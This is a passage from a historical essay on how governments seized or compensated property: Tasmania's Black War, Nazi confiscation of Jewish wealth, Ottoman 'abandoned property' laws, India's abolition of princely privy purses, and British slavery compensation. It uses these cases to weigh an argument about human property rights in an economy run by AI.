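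Arthur then relied on George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, who travelled with Aboriginal guides and persuaded the remaining bands to surrender. Robinson seems to have promised some of them that they could return to their country. Instead the government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast, where most died, largely of disease. In 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, insisting that they had made an agreement with Arthur and were not prisoners. The next year the government moved the last 47 to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

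Robinson's dealings with Aboriginal leaders suggest that Britain could have negotiated with the Tasmanians, and Arthur later thought that the colony should have made a treaty at the start. In 1840 Britain did make one with Māori, who were far more numerous and better armed. Guive Assadi, who uses these conquests in an argument about AI systems, says in an interview, Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, however, that the Tasmanians had no tribal government that Britain could have negotiated with.

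Historians still argue about how many people the colonists killed. Most recent estimates of deaths in the Black War are between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people and a little over 200 colonists. In 2002 Keith Windschuttle accepted only about 120 Aboriginal deaths as plausibly documented and blamed disease for most of the decline. He found some errors in other historians' footnotes. But settlers who killed Aboriginal people had good reason not to report it, so a count of only recorded killings is almost certainly too low. Historians also disagree about whether to call the destruction genocide, since both the government in London and Arthur said they wanted to prevent extermination.

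Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", though he mentions descendants of Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. The claim of extinction is wrong. It dates from the death in 1876 of Truganini, whom colonists described as the last Tasmanian, but families on the Bass Strait islands and elsewhere kept their Aboriginal identity. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Indigenous in the 2021 census, although people disagree about who should count as Indigenous. In *Mabo v. Queensland* (1992), the High Court of Australia rejected terra nullius and held that native title could survive where a people had kept its connection with the land and no government had validly extinguished it. Tasmania's parliament has since returned some places to the Aboriginal community, including the settlement site on Flinders Island.

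### How common was total expropriation?

Assadi thinks that conquest with total expropriation and genocide has been "quite rare", and that the Tasmanian case comes closest. He points out that the Spanish turned Aztec royalty into nobles, and that British India left some princes with their lands and titles. In northern China, he says, some Mongols wanted to clear out the farmers and turn the country into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the ruler that taxing them would be more profitable. When Filan brings up Roman enslavement, Assadi replies that the Romans did not take most of the land in Gaul or enslave everyone there. This is probably right, though Caesar's armies did enslave a great many Gauls.

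Assadi's position is well supported if total expropriation means that nearly everyone loses everything, because conquerors usually wanted somebody to work the land and pay. But landowners were often much less safe than the population as a whole. English lords lost more than nine-tenths of their landed income in twenty years, and Irish Catholics lost about three-quarters of their share of the land in sixty-two years, while most of the people who farmed the land remained. Anyone who lives on income from property is in the lords' position, so the peasants' survival is little reassurance.

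He explains the Tasmanian case by the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared system of property. Neither factor explains what happened in England or Ireland. The Normans had no great technical advantage over the English, and Irish Catholics held their estates under English law, with deeds that English courts had long recognised. Both groups lost most of their land even though the people who took it knew who owned it.

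Being useful to their conquerors did not fully protect people either. Spanish colonists in the Caribbean needed the labour of the Taíno, who lived on the larger islands, but forced work, violence and disease killed most of them within a few decades. The colonists then bought enslaved Africans. Four conquests are too few to show how often such things happened. The surviving evidence probably makes total expropriation look rarer than it was, because peoples who lost everything left fewer records and fewer descendants to bring claims.

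## The legal seizure of Jewish property in Nazi Germany

Germany's Jews lost much of their property in peacetime and to their own government, whereas the English, Irish and Aboriginal landowners lost theirs through war. In 1933 Germany had about half a million Jews, less than 1 percent of its population. They owned houses under the same laws as other Germans and could defend their titles in the same courts. Tax officials, notaries, bank clerks and bailiffs did much of the work of dispossessing them.

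### Forced sales

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and on 1 April the Nazi Party organised a boycott of Jewish shops. No law yet obliged Jewish owners to sell, but customers stayed away, town councils cancelled contracts, and Party members threatened owners or had them arrested. Competitors and employees then offered to buy. Buyers knew that owners often couldn't wait for a better offer, and commonly paid for the stock and machinery but little or nothing for goodwill, the value of a firm's name and regular customers. The Nazis called these transfers "Aryanization". There were roughly 100,000 Jewish businesses in 1933, and about 40,000 were left by April 1938.

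*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) explains that large Jewish companies were safer at first because the government wanted jobs and did not target firms that mattered to the economic recovery. After the Nuremberg racial laws of 1935, the government began to pursue large Jewish firms too.

### The price of leaving

In 1931, during a banking crisis, the government of the day restricted the movement of money abroad and introduced the Reich Flight Tax. This took 25 percent of a rich emigrant's wealth. At first it applied only to people with more than 200,000 Reichsmarks or a high income, but the Nazi government lowered the threshold so that middle-class families had to pay too. (From 1934 a Reichsmark was officially worth about 40 American cents.)

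From 1934 officials credited the money emigrants had left after tax to a blocked account in Germany, and the Reichsbank, the central bank, exchanged only part of it for foreign currency. Ritschl (2019), in *Financial Destruction*, estimates that someone who left in 1937 with 100,000 marks paid 25,000 in tax. The Reichsbank exchanged a tenth of the remaining 75,000, so the emigrant arrived abroad with the equivalent of 7,500.

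| Year from April | Flight tax collected (million marks) | Share of remaining money exchanged | Share of wealth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 17.6 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1934 | 38.1 | 80% | 40% |
| 1935 | 45.3 | 35% | 74% |
| 1936 | 69.9 | 19% | 86% |
| 1937 | 81.4 | 10% | 92.5% |

The real losses were probably higher, because Ritschl assumes that officials treated Jewish emigrants no worse than others who wanted foreign currency, which he thinks is clearly false. The figures for the first two years are also uncertain. Those he quotes from the historian Frank Bajohr rise steadily, from 20 percent in 1933 to 65 percent in 1934 and 90 percent by June 1938.

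Jews who emigrated to Palestine could keep more of their money than other Jewish emigrants. Under an agreement of August 1933 between the German government and Zionist organisations, they paid marks into an account used to buy German goods, which gave Germany exports, and got part of the money back when importers in Palestine sold the goods.

The confiscation worked against the government's aim of getting Jews to leave. Until 1938, a Jewish owner who stayed paid no special tax on wealth, while one who left lost most of their wealth. Ritschl thinks this helped keep emigration relatively low until 1937. In late 1938, when many more people were trying to get out, officials cut the foreign currency available to emigrants to almost nothing.

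### Registration, levy and compulsory sale

In 1936 officials considered a levy on the wealth of all German Jews but put it aside, possibly because they feared foreign retaliation. In April 1938, a month after Germany annexed Austria, Hermann Göring, who was in charge of preparing the economy for war, ordered Jews to declare their wealth if it exceeded 5,000 marks. The decree, printed in Proveana's *Verordnung über die Anmeldung des Vermögens von Juden*, also applied to Jews' non-Jewish spouses. Owners had to declare the price each asset would fetch under normal conditions, even if buyers were now offering less. Declared wealth in Germany, excluding Austria, came to 5.1 billion marks after debts.

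On 9 and 10 November 1938, Nazis burned synagogues, wrecked thousands of shops, killed at least 91 people and sent about 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. Göring then imposed a levy of one billion marks on German Jews. The finance ministry set it at 20 percent of the wealth declared in April, payable in four instalments, and added a fifth instalment in October 1939, raising the total to 25 percent. The family in the example would owe 10,000 marks, half of what it could get for the house. The government also took the insurance money for the wrecked shops and made the owners pay for repairs. Göring said the levy would help with a critical shortage of public funds.

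The levy applied only to Jews of German nationality. Jews with foreign passports had governments that could complain or retaliate, and in April the regime had required them to declare only their property inside Germany.

Another decree of 12 November, translated in Jewish Virtual Library's *Regulation for the Elimination of the Jews from the Economic Life*, barred Jews from keeping shops, practising a craft independently or heading a firm from 1 January 1939. In December the government gave itself the power to appoint trustees who could sell a Jewish firm without the owner's agreement. The proceeds usually went into a blocked account, from which the owner could draw only an allowance, much as guardians had rationed Osage money. Jews also had to deposit their shares at a bank and hand over jewellery and gold for a fraction of their value.

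### Forfeiture by deportation

In the autumn of 1941 the police began deporting Jews from Germany to ghettos and killing sites in the east. Under the Eleventh Decree of 25 November 1941, Jews who lived abroad lost their citizenship, and their property passed to the Reich. The decree applied even to Jews the police had deported, so they forfeited everything when they crossed the border. The confiscations did not require a conviction by a court. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, from the post-war trials, notes that the chief of the Security Police decided on them.

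Before they were deported, families had to fill in long forms listing their possessions, and a bailiff handed them the confiscation notice. The decree did not cover people sent to Auschwitz or the Theresienstadt ghetto in Bohemia, which did not count as foreign, so officials confiscated their property under other laws, such as those against enemies of the state. A 1943 decree filled a remaining gap by giving the state the property of any Jew who died. According to JTA's *Nazi Decree Removes Jews in Reich and Protectorate from Jurisdiction of Courts*, the same decree also left the police to punish Jews without trial.

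Many elderly people sent to Theresienstadt had signed contracts for what they believed was a place in an old people's home. They paid the Reichsvereinigung, an association the government had set up to control the remaining Jews. It also had to ask deportees for a quarter of their remaining cash, supposedly for food on the journey. Former finance ministry officials wrote in 1947 that this money had undoubtedly paid for the trains as well.

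### One family's losses

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, was eighty-one and living in Vienna when Germany annexed Austria. Nazi paramilitaries raided his flat and took 6,000 schillings, about 4,000 marks. Officials appointed a commissioner, Anton Sauerwald, to close his publishing house. The tax office then charged him 31,329 marks in flight tax, which was levied at 25 percent and so implies wealth of about 125,000 marks. Freud could not leave until someone paid the tax, and his friend Marie Bonaparte, a French princess, advanced the money. American diplomats spoke up for him, and Sauerwald kept quiet about evidence that Freud had money abroad. Freud left for London in June 1938 and took most of his collection of antiquities.

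Four of Freud's sisters, all in their seventies, stayed behind. He and his brother Alexander left them 160,000 schillings, about 107,000 marks. If the sisters divided it equally, each had nearly 27,000 marks, and the levy would have taken about 6,700 of that. In June 1942 the police deported the sisters to Theresienstadt. One died there, and the Nazis murdered the other three, probably at Treblinka. Any money they still had would have gone to the Reich.

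### Who gained

Ritschl calculates that the treasury received about 2.65 billion marks from 1938 onwards. The levy brought in 1.13 billion, the flight tax 0.69 billion and confiscations 0.83 billion, although the last figure includes a budget estimate for 1944. He compares this total with the 4.5 billion marks of wealth implied by the levy's proceeds, and thinks the state collected at most 70 percent of what Jews had registered, even counting the cash and land left in the Reichsvereinigung. In one passage he concludes that private buyers must have gained the rest by paying far below market value, but he ends by suggesting that the owners had probably used it up.

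Businesses and private buyers gained from the seizures. Competitors bought Jewish firms cheaply or took over their customers when they closed. Banks earned commissions for arranging sales and lent money to the buyers. Finance offices auctioned deportees' furniture, bedding and crockery, often in public. Bajohr estimates that at least 100,000 people in Hamburg and the surrounding region bought such goods, many of which had been shipped from the homes of Jews in the Netherlands. From 1940 the government demanded part of the buyers' "excess" profits from Aryanization, which suggests that officials knew the prices had been too low.

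According to Tooze, in *Solicitous dictatorship*, the historian Götz Aly argued that plunder paid for about 70 percent of Germany's war. Most of that came from the economies of occupied countries, and *Was Nazi Germany an Accommodating Dictatorship* still finds that Aly overestimates the role of plunder. German Jews owned too little to have paid for much of the war. Ritschl estimates that they owned 0.75 percent of the country's physical capital and made up 0.77 percent of its population. They were overrepresented among the very rich, but most were not rich. Ritschl concludes that the loot was too small to explain the Holocaust economically. Hatred evidently mattered more than the revenue, although the government welcomed the money in 1938.

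### Did other owners take fright?

Huber and colleagues measured one cost of the persecution to German companies. They collected the names of senior managers at all 655 German firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange in 1932 and identified those with at least one Jewish grandparent, who held nearly 16 percent of the posts. That proportion had fallen by about a third by the end of 1933 and almost to zero by 1938. The researchers then compared share prices from 1929 to 1943 at firms that had many, few or no Jewish managers in 1932. They used the 1932 figures because the timing of later dismissals might have depended on how well a firm was doing.

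Until January 1933, the share prices of firms with and without Jewish managers moved together. Afterwards, the share price of the average firm that had employed Jewish managers, who made up 22 percent of its senior management, fell about 10 percent behind those of firms that had employed none, and it was still behind in 1943. Its dividends fell by about 7.5 percent, and its yearly profits, as a share of its assets, fell by 4.1 percentage points. Share prices fell only where Jewish managers had accounted for a large part of the firm's university graduates or its links to other companies. Firms that the Nazis favoured also suffered, so official hostility probably does not explain the losses.

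Huber and colleagues estimate the total loss of market value at about 1.04 billion marks, or 1.8 percent of national income, which is close to what the levy raised. Because shareholders bore this loss while the treasury received the levy, the officials who drove the policy had little reason to take the loss into account.

Most of this cost belongs under lost trade in the taking condition. It is weak evidence about the fear of being next, because if the persecution had frightened all investors and lowered every firm's share price equally, a comparison between firms would not have shown it. German share prices generally rose after 1933, but this doesn't prove that investors were calm, since the economy was recovering and the government was spending heavily on weapons.

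The share prices of firms that the public regarded as Jewish held up until 1935, fell to their lowest point in 1939 and had fully recovered by 1943, after non-Jews had taken over the firms. Investors seem to have thought that a firm was in danger only while it had Jewish owners.

In the mid-1930s the government also sold its shares in several large banks and companies to private investors. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that private property in industry was more than a formality. Firms had ample room to choose what to produce and where to invest, and the state usually offered them a choice of contracts even for war projects. The state thus enforced property rights selectively, largely respecting those of industrial firms while seizing the property of Jews.

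Hayes (2008) argues in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* that Buchheim and Scherner ignore how frightened business leaders were. The government had forced the aircraft maker Junkers into a sale in 1933 and made companies finance a synthetic fuel firm in 1934. In 1937 it virtually confiscated the steel companies' iron ore fields at Salzgitter, after Göring threatened to prosecute their leaders for economic sabotage. In October 1938, three weeks before the pogrom, Göring demanded another billion marks of exports and said he would appoint a commissioner with power to seize industries that fell short. The minutes of a meeting of steel and coal executives, probably written by the chairman of the largest steel company, include a warning that business had never been in such danger.

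Hayes makes a strong case that other owners were afraid, but not that the treatment of the Jews had frightened them. The executives feared losing their firms if they failed to produce what the state wanted, and they could protect themselves by producing it. Jewish owners could not protect themselves this way. Irish Catholics had been able to save their estates by changing their religion, but the Nazis classified people by their grandparents, so even Christians of Jewish descent could lose their posts and property.

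Fear among other property holders also hurt the government less than it had hurt the Stuarts, because the currency controls that kept Jewish wealth in Germany applied to everyone. From 1936, a sabotage law also made hiding wealth abroad punishable by death. Most industrialists kept their firms, so their experience poorly fits Martin Niemöller's lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another, which people now also quote about AI.

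### Restitution

Restitution began because Germany lost the war and foreign armies occupied it. In November 1947 the American military government issued Law 59, which ordered the return of identifiable property such as houses, land and firms, and the British and French adopted similar rules. The American law presumed that Jews who sold after 15 September 1935, the date of the Nuremberg Laws, had done so under duress. To keep the property, a buyer generally had to show that he had paid a fair price and that the sale would have taken place without the Nazis. Former owners who recovered property had to refund what they had actually received, at one new mark for ten old ones. Many lived abroad and took a cash settlement instead of the property. Buyers formed associations to fight the law.

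Where whole families had died, Jewish successor organisations could claim the property and use the money for survivors, although heirless property normally goes to the state. Laws of the 1950s compensated people for imprisonment, ruined health, lost careers and goods that nobody could return, such as auctioned furniture. In 1952 West Germany also agreed to pay 3 billion Deutschmarks to Israel and 450 million to a body representing Jewish survivors elsewhere. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer thought the agreement was right and also wanted the trust of the Western powers. Parliament approved it in 1953, but 86 members abstained and Adenauer needed the opposition's votes to pass it.

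Many victims got little or nothing for decades. East Germany kept the property it had nationalised, and owners or their heirs could claim it only after reunification in 1990. Few survivors in communist eastern Europe received anything. In 1956 West Germany's highest civil court refused to treat deportations of Roma before 1943 as racial persecution, a view it partly reversed in 1963. Most surviving forced labourers had to wait for a fund of about 10 billion marks that the German state and companies set up in 2000. West Germany's constitutional court held in 1968 that the Eleventh Decree had been so unjust that it was never valid law, but by then many of the people who had lost property under it were dead.

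### The Ottoman "abandoned property" laws

The Ottoman Empire had already used similar steps against its Armenian citizens. In 1915 the government deported most of them towards the Syrian desert, and between about 600,000 and 1.5 million died in massacres or of hunger and disease. Regulations of June 1915 classed the homes and goods they left behind as "abandoned" and set up commissions to list, store and auction them. A law of September 1915 required commissions to sell the property, pay the owners' debts and hold the balance in the owners' names. Senator Ahmed Rıza objected in parliament that the owners had not abandoned anything, because the government had driven them out.

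Unlike the Eleventh Decree, the Ottoman law left deportees a legal claim to the money, but the historians Taner Akçam and Ümit Kurt found no sign that the state ever paid them. Muslim refugees from the Balkans received many of the houses, and local notables and officials took much of the rest.

After the Ottoman defeat, a government in Istanbul under Allied occupation ordered in January 1920 that the property be returned, and some survivors recovered their homes. The nationalist government in Ankara cancelled the order in September 1922, after winning its war against Greece. In 1927, after the Allied troops had left, a Turkish law allowed the government to strip citizenship from people who had stayed abroad during that war, which made it still harder for survivors to claim their property.

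## India's princes and their guaranteed pensions

In 1950 the Constitution of India guaranteed tax-free annual payments, called privy purses, to 284 princes who had given up their states. The princes were rich, and several sat in Parliament. When the government tried to stop the payments in 1970, the princes won in the Supreme Court. A year later Parliament removed the guarantee from the Constitution without compensation.

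### Treaties with the Crown

Britain governed only part of India directly. Maharajas, nawabs and lesser chiefs ruled more than 560 princely states under British supervision. *Die Streichung der Fürstenabfindungen* (Vollmer, 1975), a German study of how the princes' pensions ended, reports that these states covered 48 percent of the territory that became India and held 28 percent of its people. Justice Shah explained in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India* (1970) that forty states had treaties with the Crown and many others had looser engagements. The princes ran their states' internal affairs, while Britain controlled war and foreign relations.

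In the 1840s and 1850s the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several states, including some whose rulers had died without a natural son. In 1857 much of northern India rebelled. The rebellion was especially strong in Awadh, which Dalhousie had annexed the year before. The Rani of Jhansi, whose state he had also annexed, became one of the rebellion's leaders. Most other princes stayed loyal or neutral, and some sent troops to help the British.

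The Crown took over from the East India Company in 1858 and accepted the Company's treaties with the princes as binding. In 1860 Lord Canning, Dalhousie's successor, recommended keeping the princes permanently, and the British began to recognise adopted heirs. If the British deposed a prince for gross misconduct, they installed a successor and left the state intact. This suited Britain, because the princes paid for their own administrations and the 1857 rebellion had shown how dangerous rulers could be when they feared annexation.

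The princes' treaties with Britain offered less protection than they appeared to. In 1926 the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, claimed to deal with Britain as an equal. The viceroy, Lord Reading, replied that British supremacy did not depend on treaties alone and that Britain could intervene in any state when its own interests or the welfare of the people required it.

The Indian Independence Act of 1947 ended the treaties. The princes had long insisted that the Crown must not transfer its powers over them to an Indian government without their consent. Britain respected this by letting the powers lapse. Each prince was now independent in theory, but he had lost British protection, and most of the states lay inside or beside the new India.

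### What the princes signed away

Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible for the states, at first asked the princes for control of only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Nearly all the princes of states next to India agreed by 15 August 1947, in documents that left them sovereign in everything else and free to reject any future constitution. Over the next two years Patel and his chief official, V. P. Menon, persuaded them to give up the rest. Shah counted 216 states that merged into neighbouring provinces, 61 that came under the central government and 275 that joined new unions of states.

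Patel told the Constituent Assembly that nothing could have forced the princes to merge. Vollmer thinks Patel combined inducements with the threat of the Indian army.

Officials based each purse on the state's past revenue. Under one common formula, a prince received 15 percent of the first 100,000 rupees, 10 percent of the next 400,000 and 7.5 percent of anything above that, up to a maximum purse of one million. A state with a revenue of 2 million rupees would have given its ruler 167,500 a year. Eleven princes received more than the maximum. In 1970 the Maharaja of Mysore had the largest purse, 2.6 million rupees, or about $350,000, and the ruler of Kotodia had the smallest, 192 rupees.

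The ruler of Gwalior, Jivaji Rao Scindia, received 2.5 million rupees a year. His agreement also let him keep his private property, titles and personal privileges, and the Government of India signed a guarantee of all its terms. Such privileges across India included exemption from customs duty and protection from lawsuits unless the government consented.

About 278 rulers received no purse. Many had governed only a few villages and became landlords there instead. State governments abolished this class of landlord, mostly in the 1950s and with limited compensation, so these rulers soon lost most of the land they had received in exchange for their powers.

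Article 291 of the Constitution exempted the princes' privy purses from income tax and charged them to the national treasury, so Parliament did not vote on them each year. Article 362 required legislatures and ministers to give "due regard" to the princes' personal privileges. But Article 363 barred the courts from hearing disputes about the agreements that had promised these purses and privileges.

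Patel called the purses a small price for a bloodless revolution. He estimated that they came to about a quarter of what the princes had been spending on themselves. According to Menon, the princes handed over 770 million rupees in cash, as well as palaces, villages and aeroplanes. The cash alone would have paid for thirteen years of purses at their initial cost of 58 million rupees a year.

### The ruler who refused

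Hyderabad was the most populous princely state. Its Nizam, Mir Osman Ali Khan, reputedly the richest man in the world, was a Muslim, and most of his subjects were Hindus. He refused to join India, and in November 1947 he obtained a one-year agreement that left relations as they were. A Muslim militia, the Razakars, attacked his opponents, and communists led a peasant revolt in the east of the state. India restricted Hyderabad's trade, and the Nizam appealed to the United Nations.

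Indian troops invaded on 13 September 1948, and the Nizam surrendered within five days. In the weeks that followed, Hindu mobs, sometimes helped by soldiers, killed large numbers of Muslims. Investigators sent by the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, estimated that at least 27,000 to 40,000 people had died during and after the invasion. The government did not publish their report.

The Nizam got better terms than most princes who had signed willingly. He remained ceremonial head of the state until 1956. His purse, the largest of any prince's, was at first about 4.3 million rupees a year and later fell to 2 million. He surrendered his crown estates in exchange for an annual payment. Presumably the government found a cooperative Nizam useful while it was establishing its authority in Hyderabad. Around the time of the surrender, his finance minister moved about £1 million to a London account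 held by Pakistan's high commissioner. In 2019 an English court awarded the money, by then about £35 million, to India and the Nizam's heirs.

### Twenty years later

For almost two decades the finance ministry paid the purses without controversy. In 1967 the ruling Congress party lost many seats in a general election, and its left wing persuaded it to adopt a programme that included nationalising banks and ending the purses. Even the party's conservatives voted for this. Vollmer suspects that nobody expected the purses to end, since twelve former princes sat in the lower house as Congress members and two of them were ministers.

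The government had little money to gain from ending the purses. *Speech of Shri Morarji R Desai*, the finance minister's budget speech of February 1969, put the central government's current spending for 1968–69 at about 27.5 billion rupees. The purses, at their original total of 58 million rupees, would have been 0.2 percent of that, or roughly a tenth of a rupee for each Indian. Prices had also about doubled since 1950, and the agreements did not allow the purses to rise.

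Several politicians proposed compensation. In a motion recorded by the Lok Sabha (1969), the lower house of parliament, Rabi Ray suggested a final payment of seven times the ruler's annual purse or one million rupees, whichever was smaller. The ruler of Kotodia would have received 1,344 rupees, and the Maharaja of Mysore a million, which was less than five months' income. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, later promised a scheme that would also favour the holders of small purses, but gave no figures.

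Most members of the princes' association, the Concord of Princes, refused to discuss terms. They feared that the government could break a new settlement as easily as the old one. The fear was reasonable, but by refusing to negotiate they lost their best chance of being paid.

In September 1970 the Lok Sabha voted 332 to 154 for a constitutional amendment to end the purses. The upper house, the Rajya Sabha, voted 149 to 75 in favour, one vote short of the required two-thirds. A few hours later the cabinet advised President V. V. Giri to withdraw recognition from every prince. He did so that night, and the purses stopped at once.

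### The Supreme Court rules for the princes

Madhav Rao Scindia, who had succeeded his father Jivaji Rao in Gwalior, challenged the order with several other princes. The government relied on Article 366(22), which defined a ruler as someone whom the President recognised "for the time being". It argued that the President had inherited the British Crown's power to make and unmake princes, that a purse was a political pension and not property, and that Article 363 barred the courts from hearing the dispute.

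On 15 December 1970 the Supreme Court declared the order invalid. Shah, writing for seven of the eleven judges, held that the President had power only to identify each state's ruler and had a duty to keep the institution going. The President therefore could not use the definition of a ruler to abolish the guarantees that depended on it. In 1951 and 1961 the President had withdrawn recognition from individual princes, but each time he had recognised a successor.

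The Court also rejected the claim about the Crown's powers because the princes were now Indian citizens, and a government can act against its citizens only under the law. It held that a purse was property, and that Article 363 did not apply because the right to the money came from Article 291, not the old agreements. Shah expressly left open whether Parliament could abolish the purses by amending the Constitution.

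Two judges dissented. G. K. Mitter thought the order unjustified but believed that Article 363 prevented the Court from saying so. A. N. Ray accepted the government's case throughout. In 1973 the government made Ray chief justice ahead of three more senior judges, all of whom had ruled for the princes. It probably passed them over mainly because of their votes that year in a case about limits on Parliament's power.

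### The Twenty-sixth Amendment

Unlike Georgia, which had ignored *Worcester v. Georgia*, Gandhi's government accepted the Scindia judgment and set out to change the law on which it rested. Late in December 1970 Gandhi had Parliament dissolved and called an early election. Vollmer reports that Congress did not mention the purses in the campaign, because it needed the goodwill of local princes in many areas. Congress won more than two-thirds of the seats in March 1971, and that month the President announced that abolishing the purses was a priority.

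The Maharaja of Baroda now urged the other princes to compromise. In August they discussed giving up part of each purse voluntarily, or paying a share into a public trust, with larger contributions from those who received more. But Congress no longer needed their agreement. On 2 December the Lok Sabha approved the Twenty-sixth Amendment by 381 votes to 6, and a week later the Rajya Sabha passed it by 167 to 7. War with Pakistan was beginning, and the opposition did not want to oppose the government over the princes.

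*The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, published in the Gazette of India, deleted Articles 291 and 362 and extinguished "all rights, liabilities and obligations in respect of privy purse". Members of Parliament no longer discussed compensation. Indira Gandhi told them that the princes would lose some pomp and luxury, but that Parliament was "giving them the opportunity to be men".

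Some princes sued again in 1972, but the Supreme Court of India did not rule until 1993, when five judges unanimously upheld the amendment in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao etc. etc. v. Union of India*. By then the Court had decided that Parliament could amend the Constitution but not destroy its basic structure. The princes argued that their guarantees were part of that structure because they had helped to unite India. The judges replied that the country's constitutional identity was the same without the guarantees. They added that a moral obligation could not become a legal one, and that the morality of the amendment was a matter for lawmakers.

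### What the princes kept

The amendment left the princes their private palaces, land, jewels and shares. Tax law still exempted one palace per former ruler from income tax. Some rulers had already turned palaces into hotels, as the Maharaja of Jaipur did in 1957, and more did so after 1971.

Taxes and land limits that also applied to other rich Indians reduced these fortunes further. The top rate of income tax reached 97.75 percent in 1973–74, and estate duty took up to 85 percent of the largest inheritances until the government abolished it in 1985. In 1972 the central government recommended that the states limit a family of five to between 10 and 18 acres of the best irrigated land, or 54 acres of dry land. Large owners often evaded such limits by registering fields in the names of relatives or servants.

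A 1976 law limited vacant urban land to 500 square metres per owner in the biggest cities and capped compensation for the excess at 200,000 rupees. The former ruler of Kotah, who had also sued in 1970, challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld nearly all of it in 1981. A prince with a large city garden could therefore lose more from this law than from the end of a small privy purse.

Many princes did well in elections. Madhav Rao Scindia entered the Lok Sabha in 1971 and later served as a Congress minister, and his sister Vasundhara Raje became chief minister of Rajasthan. Holding office did not protect those who opposed the government. In 1975, while Indira Gandhi ruled under emergency powers, officials jailed Gayatri Devi of Jaipur, an opposition member of parliament, for alleged currency offences.

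### A broken promise or the end of a privilege?

The princes' supporters argued that the princes had given up something of great value in return for the purses, and that India had kept the states but stopped paying for them. Patel had warned in 1949 that failing to honour the guarantee would be "a breach of faith". Opposition members asked in 1970 who would trust a government that cancelled such agreements.

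Supporters of abolition answered that a democracy should not pay people for their ancestry. In a debate printed as the Rajya Sabha's *Constitution (Amendment) Bill, 1964* (1968), Banka Behary Das cited a former chief justice's remark that the privileges might come to be seen as creating a different type of citizen. Gandhi said there could be nothing immoral in wanting to end poverty and inequality. The princes' revenues had also come from taxes on subjects who mostly had no say in them.

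The democratic argument is a strong reason not to pay the princes' descendants forever, but a weaker reason to stop paying the men who had signed the agreements, or to refuse them a lump sum. Some purses, including Gwalior's, were already guaranteed only for the original ruler's lifetime, so the government could have ended the rest the same way within a generation or so at trivial cost. On balance, India broke its promise, although it had good reason to want to be free of it.

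It is hard to judge whether the breach frightened other owners. Vollmer found little public protest in 1971. The government had nationalised fourteen large banks in 1969, so businessmen already had a more direct reason to worry.

The taking condition fits the timing of the abolition better than the motive. Ending the pensions saved the treasury very little, and Indira Gandhi gained mainly a reputation for attacking privilege. But the princes had become rentiers, much as human owners might in an economy run by AI, and no longer governed anything that India needed. Their only remaining leverage was their influence over local voters, which Congress no longer needed after winning its majority in March 1971.

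## Who was paid when slavery, serfdom and samurai stipends ended

India's princes lost their pensions without compensation, but nineteenth-century governments that abolished a whole form of property more often paid its holders. Britain paid slaveholders, Russia paid nobles for land that their serfs had farmed, and Japan gave samurai bonds to replace their hereditary incomes. Former slaves and serfs rarely received compensation, and in Russia and Haiti they had to help pay their former owners.

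### Britain

On 28 August 1833 Parliament passed an act to free more than 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean, from August 1834. It set aside £20 million for their owners. Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* puts this at about £1.96 billion in August 2022 prices. According to The Independent, the £20 million equalled 40 percent of government spending in 1834.

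Slaveholders and their creditors sat in both houses of Parliament, and British law had long recognised their title. Ministers first offered a loan of £15 million, then replaced it with a larger grant after the planters' representatives objected. Many members who hated slavery also agreed to compensation, because confiscating one kind of lawful property might have made other owners fear for theirs. Compensation also encouraged slaveholders to cooperate, since they could collect it only after their colony had passed its own law ending slavery. Enslaved people had made abolition more urgent by rebelling in Jamaica at the end of 1831, but they had no say in its terms.

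Commissioners in London divided the £20 million in compensation among the colonies by the market value of the enslaved people in each. They calculated this value by multiplying the number of enslaved people by their average sale price between 1822 and 1830. The total was about £45.3 million, so the compensation covered about 44 percent of it. In Jamaica, about 311,700 people were valued at an average of £44 15s each, or £13.95 million in total, and the colony's share was £6.16 million, or nearly £20 a person. Workers were scarcer on British Guiana's sugar estates, so prices were much higher and owners received just over £50 a person. Valuers in each colony then set different rates for field workers, craftsmen, servants, young children and the old. The owner of a Jamaican estate with 200 people and a typical mix of ages and skills would have received about £3,950.

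The freed people got no money or land. Everyone over six had to stay on as an "apprentice" and work up to 45 hours a week for the former owner, in return for food, clothing and lodging but no wages. Field workers were to do this for six years. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in 1974 that the full term would have been worth about as much to the owners as the £20 million in cash, and that the two together would have covered nearly all the market value of the people they had enslaved. Protests in Britain and the colonies ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early. If Parliament had divided the £20 million among the freed people instead, each would have had about £25, roughly a year's wages for an English farm labourer.

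University College London's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership* database has since put the commissioners' records online. It covers about 40,000 claims and 47,000 people connected with them. Many were colonists who owned only a few slaves, and a large proportion were women. The 3,000 or so who lived in Britain received about half the money. John Gladstone, father of the future prime minister William Gladstone, received £106,769 for the people on nine plantations. The Independent puts this at £80 million today, but Anson and Bennett's price adjustment would make it about £10 million. The higher figure presumably allows for growth in incomes as well as prices.

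A slaveholder's award sometimes went to his creditors. Many estates were heavily mortgaged, and the bankers and merchants who had lent against them could file rival claims. The commissioners settled these disputes under ordinary property law, so a London lender might collect most of what a Jamaican planter had claimed.

The government borrowed £15 million of the £20 million in 1835 and later merged this debt into bonds that it did not finish redeeming until 2015. In the 1830s most of its revenue came from duties on goods such as tea, sugar and beer, so ordinary British families also paid for the compensation. At least one family has given some money back. Quartz reports that the Trevelyans, who received £26,989 in 1835 for people enslaved in Grenada, set up a £100,000 fund to study the lasting effects of slavery in the eastern Caribbean.

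### Haiti

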